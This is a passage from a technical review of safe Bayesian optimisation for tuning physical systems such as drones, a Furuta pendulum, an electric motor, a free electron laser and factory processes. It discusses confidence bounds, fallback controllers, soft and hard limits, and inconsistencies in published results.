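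When change is as fast as assumed, the certified safe set may instead become empty. Li and colleagues note that this can happen because no safe setting remains or because the margins exclude all the safe ones. TVSafeOpt then stops, but the physical system, such as a reactor or a drone in flight, keeps running and still needs a controller.

The operator therefore needs a fallback action that does not depend on the lapsed certificate. An ordinary safe seed may not qualify, because it only has to be safe at the start. A fallback must be safe under all the conditions that could have developed since, and the system must be able to reach it from its current state and stay there until someone finds the cause. In the reactor, turning the cooling to maximum would be a poor fallback if the worn pump is the problem. Stopping the feed might be better, provided the material already inside cannot overheat.

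Learning can resume afterwards only if the fallback or a setting near it also has more slack than the margin requires, which in the illustration means at least 0.085.

### Conditions that can be measured

Some changes need no forgetting, because a sensor can measure their cause. Suppose a reactor setting is safe with coolant at 10 °C but not at 25 °C. The learner can include the coolant temperature z as an input to the Gaussian process and certify the settings x for which

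μ(x, z) + β·s(x, z) ≤ 0

at the current z. This gives a separate certified safe set for each temperature. The learner withdraws the setting in summer and can restore it in winter using the old readings, and readings at 10 °C also provide some information about 12 °C.

Stenger and colleagues treat contextual Bayesian optimisation separately from time-varying optimisation and say that earlier reviews often overlook or conflate such variants. The difference matters for safety because a contextual method cannot respond to a cause of change it doesn't measure. For example, wear inside a pump may not affect any sensor reading until the temperature rises.

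According to Li and colleagues, existing analyses of safe contextual methods treat each condition as a separate problem with its own safe seed, and guarantee optimality only if each condition recurs often. Coolant temperatures can meet that requirement because they recur every year, but time itself cannot, since each value occurs only once.

The people or objects that a system handles can also change. Avery and colleagues allow for new patients who differ from those in the earlier records. Their learner observes the new patients for a set number of steps, then reweights the old records before calculating its bounds. This adjusts for a change in who the patients are, but if the same kind of patient began to respond differently to the treatment, the old records would be misleading however they were weighted.

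## Uses in robotics and manufacturing

Few researchers who tune real machines with Bayesian optimisation use a safe version of it. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers, published up to 2025, on tuning controllers by running them on physical hardware. Of these, 57 used the basic method without constraints or other extensions, and only 16 used safe exploration. Another ten had unknown constraints that the learner could break during the search, as long as its final choice satisfied them.

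The review lists the papers once by field and once by method. Combining the two lists gives these counts:

| Field | Papers | With safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and other locomotion | 28 | 2 |
| Laboratory demonstrators | 26 | 6 |
| Robot manipulation | 17 | 1 |
| Medical devices | 17 | 0 |
| Industry and process control | 11 | 5 |
| Vehicles | 5 | 1 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |

Some papers belong to two fields, so the middle column adds up to 112. The count of 16 is probably too low, because the search focused on robotics and control journals and conferences. For example, the lists omit the spinal stimulation trial that Sui and colleagues ran with StageOpt. Stenger and colleagues also mention but do not list a 2024 study in which Menn and co-authors used the slope-limit method behind LoSBO to tune a car's path-tracking controller.

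Industry has the highest share of safe trials, but hardly any of them involve making parts. The five safe trials tuned a free electron laser, an electric motor, two precision motion systems and a current and voltage controller. Two other trials used machines that shape material directly, a computer-controlled machine tool and a laser that melts powder into solid parts, but neither trial used a safe method.

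### Quadrotors and the choice of limits

Berkenkamp and colleagues ran their trials on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadcopter, and tracked its position with overhead cameras. They first tuned a simple controller with two gains, one for how strongly the drone reacts to being out of position and one for damping. For each candidate pair, the drone moved one metre to a new position, and the software scored five seconds of flight. The search started from a pair of gains that kept the drone stable but made it fly poorly. The researchers deliberately included gains in the search range that were certain to cause a crash.

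After 30 flights, the learner had found a controller with a fast, smooth response and had tried none below the safety threshold. The software needed less than a second on a laptop between flights, so no one had to intervene. Thirty safe flights are a good result, but too few to establish a low failure rate. If each flight independently had a 9% chance of being unsafe, all 30 would still be safe about 6% of the time.

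In this first trial, a controller counted as unsafe if it performed much worse than the seed. The printed formula does not match this rule. Scores are negative costs, so the formula's threshold of 0.95 times the seed's score means a safe controller must cost at least 5% less than the seed, and the seed itself would fail. A factor above one, such as 1.05, would match the rule in the text.

Berkenkamp and colleagues then switched to a nonlinear controller, again with two settings: a time constant, which sets how quickly the drone should respond, and a damping ratio. They now based the score on the drone's average distance from its target, and again defined safety by the score alone. Aggressive controllers score well because they get close to the target quickly, so the learner, which started from a time constant of 0.9, classified values as low as 0.3 as safe. But such controllers also amplify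 measurement errors, which can make the drone crash. This time it did, and the experimenters stopped the run after the first serious crash.

The confidence bounds may have been correct throughout this run, because a controller can score well and still be dangerous. The learner needed a different limit, since more flights or a larger β would not have fixed the problem.

A safe learner needs to limit a quantity that gets worse gradually before an accident. Crashes make a poor limit because every flight gives the same result, "no crash", until one crashes, so the results show no safety margin that could certify the next step. Five of the 110 papers in the review do treat crashes as yes-or-no results, but a learner that relies on such results has to crash to find out where crashes occur. Berkenkamp and colleagues limited the drone's highest angular velocity during the flight to 0.5 rad/s, because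 a drone that oscillates around its target turns quickly. With this limit, the learner raised the damping, which allowed a slightly faster response, and stopped expanding the safe set before it broke a limit.

In a third trial, the drone flew a circle of one-metre radius at 1 m/s. The experimenters kept the limit on angular velocity and also required an average tracking error of at most 0.2 metres. With the seed controller, the drone lagged behind its moving target and flew too small a circle. The learner corrected this without testing an unsafe controller.

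They then treated the speed as a measured condition, each time setting the highest speed for which the software could certify a controller as safe. The model used data from slower flights to predict what would be safe at faster ones. The drone reached 1.8 m/s, which takes more than three times the sideways acceleration needed at 1 m/s. At 1 m/s the drone could follow the target aggressively, but at 1.8 m/s this was unsafe, so the learner moved to larger time constants. Any higher speed would have broken the limit on tracking error.

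All these trials tuned two settings at a time, and Stenger and colleagues report that the vast majority of hardware studies tune fewer than ten. One reason may be that the search space grows quickly with each added setting. In the first quadrotor trial, each gain had a range of 0.7 and the model assumed a length-scale of 0.05, so the range was 14 length-scales wide. Dividing the search space into cells one length-scale wide gives 196 cells for two gains and would give about 7.5 million for six.

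### A second safe region on the Furuta pendulum

SafeOpt cannot leave the safe region that contains its seed, as in the example of the reactor with two safe ranges. In *GoSafe* (2021), Baumann and colleagues developed a method that can, and tested it on a real Furuta pendulum, whose pole has to stay upright.

The algorithm starts by exploring around the seed, as SafeOpt does. Once it has found the best controller there, it tries uncertified controllers elsewhere. During each of these trials, it monitors the pendulum's state. If a lower confidence bound for that state falls below a threshold, a backup controller takes over and keeps the pole balanced. The algorithm then records a score and a constraint value of zero for the failed attempt, so that the model learns to avoid that controller.

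The search triggered the backup controller several times and eventually found a second safe region. The pole never dropped over multiple runs of the whole algorithm. The global search took more trials, but it could find an optimum that SafeOpt would have missed.

The method works because the harm takes time to develop. A bad controller takes a moment to tip the pole, which gives the backup time to act. The backup also has to work from every state in which it might take over. With a press that cracks a part in a single stroke, the backup would have no time to act, so the learner would need a second seed instead.

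Baumann and colleagues also ran constrained expected improvement, an ordinary method that discourages violations without ruling them out. It multiplies a setting's expected improvement under the model by the probability that the setting satisfies the limits. A setting with an expected gain of 10 and an even chance of being unsafe scores 5, so it ranks above a certainly safe setting with an expected gain of 3. This method found an optimum similar to the safe algorithm's, so the safe algorithm's advantage on this task was that it avoided falls, not that it produced a better final controller. That advantage matters much more for expensive equipment than for a pendulum that a student can set upright again.

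*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also tunes a Furuta pendulum, but only in simulation. The experiment fixes two of the controller's four gains and searches for the other two. A method that chooses measurements by how much they reveal about safety did about as well as SafeOpt, and a third method, restricted to safe settings, took longer to find the optimum. The simulation is a reasonable way to compare search rules because every method is tested on the same pendulum, but it gives little evidence about whether the confidence bounds would hold on a machine with worn bearings and delayed signals.

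### Walking robots and reinforcement learning

Two of the 16 safe trials involved legged robots. In one, Widmer and co-authors tuned a predictive controller. According to Stenger and colleagues, Widmer's team combined safe exploration with measured conditions, as in the quadrotor's speed trial, and fixed the model's hyperparameters before the run.

In all of these trials, the learner adjusted a controller that engineers had already designed. Stenger and colleagues say this is why Bayesian optimisation needs fewer experiments than deep reinforcement learning, which trains a whole policy.

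In the earlier example from the theory of safe reinforcement learning, RL-SGF needed about 1,100 episodes to estimate the cost for a single policy update with a slack of 1, and about 114,000 with a slack of 0.1. If each episode were a five-second flight on real hardware, the first update would take about 92 minutes of flying and the second about 158 hours, not counting battery changes. A robot trained under that condition would have to do nearly all its learning in a simulator, and the guarantee would cover only the simulated robot.

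### Tuning an electric motor

Wang and colleagues tested SafeCtrlBO, their method for tuning six or more settings, on a permanent magnet synchronous motor. The motor's controller has an outer loop for speed and two inner loops for current. Each loop has two gains, and all six affect one another, so tuning the loops one at a time can miss good combinations. The supplier's model of the system came with a controller that satisfied all the limits, and the search started from that controller.

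The score rewarded a short settling time (the time until the speed stays within 2% of its target), a small overshoot and a small remaining error. A trial counted as a violation if it broke any of three limits:

- The control signal's energy had to stay below a cap that protects the hardware from excessive current.
- The remaining speed error could be at most 2.5 rad/s.
- The score had to stay above a minimum.

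Only the first was a hard limit. The other two were soft limits that steered the search away from useless controllers.

The experiment compared six safe methods, each run five times with 100 trials per run. SafeCtrlBO's best controller cut the overshoot from 11.8 to 1.0 rad/s and the settling time from 0.301 to 0.284 seconds, so nearly all the improvement was in overshoot.

The published scores do not match these measurements. Wang and colleagues print the formula for the score,

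20 × (2.5 − settling time) − 1.5 × overshoot − 4 × remaining error,

and list the three measurements for the best controller from each method. Putting the measurements into the formula gives different scores:

| Controller | Published score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 11.7 | 26.0 |
| SwarmSafeOpt | 21.4 | 8.9 |
| SwarmStageOpt | 23.7 | 34.2 |
| Line search along single gains | 13.3 | 26.4 |
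| Line search downhill | 14.7 | 22.0 |
| Line search in random directions | 12.2 | 22.7 |
| SafeCtrlBO | 28.8 | 42.7 |

SwarmSafeOpt and SwarmStageOpt are the swarm versions of SafeOpt and StageOpt. SafeCtrlBO ranks first in both columns, but in the right-hand column three of the other five methods score worse than the seed. SwarmSafeOpt scores worst there because its controller takes 1.7 seconds to settle. The listed measurements may come from different runs than the scores. Either way, the claim that every method improved on the seed is uncertain.

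### Violations of soft limits

SafeCtrlBO and SwarmSafeOpt each had 39 violations in their 500 trials, and SwarmStageOpt had 61. Wang and colleagues report that SafeCtrlBO mostly violated the minimum score, less often the limit on the remaining error, and never the hard limit. The violations occurred mainly while the learner was expanding its certified safe set.

A slow response doesn't damage the motor, but this outcome is still a failed test of the theory. The certification rule treats all three limits alike and is supposed to keep whole runs free of violations with high probability. With δ = 5% and independent runs, the probability that all five runs are free of violations should be at least 77%. A better report would also give the number of runs with at least one violation, since the guarantee applies to whole runs and the published totals don't count them.

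The three line-search methods recorded one, four and five violations, but they monitored only the minimum score. Most of SafeCtrlBO's 39 violations were of that limit, so it fell below the minimum score at least 20 times. The line searches were therefore more cautious, but they also gained much less.

Wang and colleagues considered removing the minimum score requirement, which would have eliminated most of the recorded violations. They kept it because without it the learner would have spent more trials on poor controllers. They advise matching the limits to the machine. If trials are cheap, the engineer can use wide margins. If trials are expensive but the hardware has its own protection, softer performance limits speed up the search, while limits on current and voltage should stay strict. On a drone, where one bad controller can cause a crash, the learning algorithm should never be the only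 protection.

With their model, the original test for expanders took about 48 seconds of computing time per trial, and their simpler rule took about 28 seconds. Over 100 trials, this saves about half an hour.

König and co-authors also ran safe trials on drives, working on a rotational motion system in 2021, a precision motion system in 2023 and motion systems for the semiconductor industry in 2025. In 2021, they combined safe exploration with measured conditions on the hardware. They also let the drive's damping drift steadily, but only in simulation.

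### Forty settings on a particle accelerator

The Swiss Free Electron Laser accelerates electrons to produce short, bright X-ray pulses for experiments. Operators regularly have to retune it, which takes time away from the experiments. Kirschner and colleagues used their line-search method to raise the energy of the pulses by adjusting 5 to 40 settings that the machine's experts had selected.

An accelerator suits this kind of learning because trials are fast. The machine fires 25 pulses a second, and the software averaged ten per reading, so each reading took 0.4 seconds. In about 15 minutes, the learner completed 600 steps and reached a higher pulse energy than the previous expert setting, which operators had found with the help of a random search. By comparison, the quadrotor learner had only 30 flights to tune two gains.

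In normal operation, the number of electrons lost along the way had to stay below a cap, and the pulse energy had to stay above a minimum for the scientists using the beam. The monitors for electron losses were unavailable during the tests for technical reasons, so the learner enforced only the minimum energy. The safe version kept to this limit and improved faster than the version without it, because the limit kept it out of poor regions. The trial did not test the cap on electron losses, which is more relevant to safety.

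To compare their method with standard practice, Kirschner and colleagues deliberately detuned the machine, then ran their method and Nelder–Mead, a common search method at accelerators, twice each from the same starting point. Their method was faster and reached a higher final energy. However, they used the version without safety limits, so the comparison does not measure how much enforcing those limits reduces performance. The result with 40 settings comes from a single successful run.

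### What changes in a factory

A constraint violation often ends the experiment in robotics, but in manufacturing it often just produces a bad part. Suppose a faster grinding cycle would save €0.10 per part on 100,000 parts a year, and a scrapped part costs €50. The yearly saving of €10,000 would pay for 200 scrapped parts, so scrapping 20 while learning the faster cycle is well worth it. If a bad setting can instead break a €20,000 spindle, a single violation costs as much as the faster cycle saves in two years.

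A factory needs different kinds of limits for the part and for the machine. A quality limit can have a failure budget, a fixed number of violations that the learner may use up. Stenger and colleagues place methods that allow such a budget between safe and constrained optimisation. The limits that protect the machine and its operators need a safe optimisation method and interlocks that don't depend on any model.

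Khosravi and co-authors used constrained expected improvement, the method from the pendulum comparison, to tune a computer-controlled machine tool. This choice is reasonable if violating a constraint leaves a rough surface, but not if it causes a collision.

Quality readings also arrive late, because an inspector can measure a part only after the machine has made it. If a part takes two minutes and the inspection takes an hour, the machine makes 30 more parts before the result arrives. A learner that keeps using a new setting while it waits risks 31 bad parts, but it can limit the risk to one part by returning to its seed after the first.

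Losses during learning also matter more in a factory than in a laboratory. A robotics group usually wants one good controller at the end and doesn't mind 30 poor flights on the way, but a factory sells what it makes during tuning. Stenger and colleagues therefore recommend counting the loss from every trial when tuning takes place in production.

Changing a setting can be slow, as when a process temperature takes a long time to change between batches. SafeOpt always measures the most uncertain useful setting, so it may jump from one end of its certified safe set to the other and back. If a furnace needs an hour to settle after each jump, a method that takes small steps may finish sooner even if it needs more trials.

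Tool wear also shrinks the true safe set, but it is easier to handle than the cooling pump's wear. Suppose a cutting tool lasts for 100 parts, and surface roughness rises by 0.002 µm with each part, or 0.2 µm over the tool's life. A learner that ignores wear must leave 0.2 µm of slack with a fresh tool to stay safe until the next change. If it includes the number of parts since the last change as a measured condition, it can use faster settings early on and slow down later. Data from old tools remain useful because every count from 1 to 100 recurs with each new tool, whereas calendar times don't recur. The learner still needs a margin for differences between tools, and sudden tool breakage has to be handled separately.

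Published work on production processes tends to address only one of these difficulties at a time. Kavas and co-authors used the basic method to tune laser powder bed fusion in 2025. In 2024, Cho and co-authors used a time-varying model to tune a predictive controller for a plasma-assisted deposition process. Stenger and colleagues do not list that study among the hardware trials. They find that most papers that extend the basic method do so in only one way, and that practice outside the laboratory lags behind the available methods.

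### Existing settings as seeds

A factory usually has a better safe seed than a robotics laboratory, because it already runs at some setting and has records of the results. After thousands of parts, the engineer knows the slack at that setting almost exactly, but the learner may still be unable to move far from it.

Take a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, a standard deviation of 1 before any data and β = 3. If the learner knows the slack at the seed exactly but has no other data, its first step can be at most this long:

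| Slack at the seed | Longest first step, in length-scales |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 |

The uncertainty is entirely about the neighbouring settings, so more readings at the seed would not lengthen the step. Production settings may well have little slack because earlier engineers have already pushed them towards the limits. In that case, an older, slower setting with more slack can be the better seed. Records of small past variations in the settings also help because they contain information about slopes.

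For ordinary Bayesian optimisation, Stenger and colleagues recommend starting with four more trials than there are settings (ten trials for six settings), spread over the whole search range. A safe learner cannot start this way because most of those trials would not be certified as safe. It therefore has less information early on, when its model is most likely to be wrong.

A new machine has no production record, so its seed may have to come from a simulator. A controller chosen there may work well only on the simulated machine. To guard against this, Stenger and colleagues describe testing each candidate on many simulated versions with different random properties, or deliberately searching for the version on which it fails. A seed chosen this way will perform worse than one tuned to a single simulation, but that matters little because the learner will improve it.

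### Theorems and rules of thumb

The quadrotor and pendulum trials did not use the confidence multipliers (β) that their theorems require. Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2 on the quadrotor, and Baumann and colleagues used β = 3 on the pendulum. König and co-authors also used β = 2 on the rotational drive. The quadrotor experimenters also did without the Lipschitz constant and fixed the length-scales by judgement.

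A calculation based on the quadrotor experiments shows why. With the nonlinear controller, the slack in angular velocity was typically below 0.1 rad/s. The model assumed a prior standard deviation of 0.25 and a measurement error of 0.1. If the measured slack is exactly 0.1 on every flight with one controller, five flights are enough to certify that controller with β = 2, but 54 are needed with β = 7.3, the value from the earlier example of a frequentist bound. With the larger β, the learner would have to fly the seed controller 54 times before it could certify any neighbour with the same slack or less.

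Berkenkamp and colleagues describe a constant β as roughly limiting the failure probability in each trial instead of over the whole run, which is fair if the model is right. On the accelerator, operators could watch plots of the model's predictions along each line and adjust its hyperparameters by hand. This may well prevent violations, because an experienced operator can see when a model doesn't fit. But the theorem assumes a kernel fixed in advance, so it no longer applies once operators adjust the hyperparameters.

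The trials also differ in what they compare. The pendulum trial included an ordinary constrained method, and the accelerator trial included both an expert's setting and a standard search method. The motor trial compared only safe methods with one another and with the supplier's controller. The quadrotor trial mainly compared two definitions of safety. None of the trials measured how many accidents a skilled engineer would cause while tuning the same machine by hand, which a plant manager would want to know.

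Stenger and colleagues criticise the field for relying on individual case studies, in which a method may succeed because its settings happen to suit the task. They recommend repeating each experiment with several random starting points, tuning competing methods as carefully as the new one, and inspecting the machine's movements as well as its score. The crash with the nonlinear quadrotor controller shows why movements should be inspected, since the danger could not be seen from the scores alone.

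Their review covers only Bayesian optimisation, so it would not include trials of Reliable Frank-Wolfe. Fereydounian and colleagues tested that algorithm on a simulated cutting machine, but a hardware trial using its theoretical sample sizes seems impractical. In the earlier example, with ten settings and noisy gradients, it needed ten billion readings of the limits, ignoring constants. These would take almost 13 years at the accelerator's rate of 25 pulses a second, with one reading per pulse. The ten million readings for Safe Frank-Wolfe would take less than five days.
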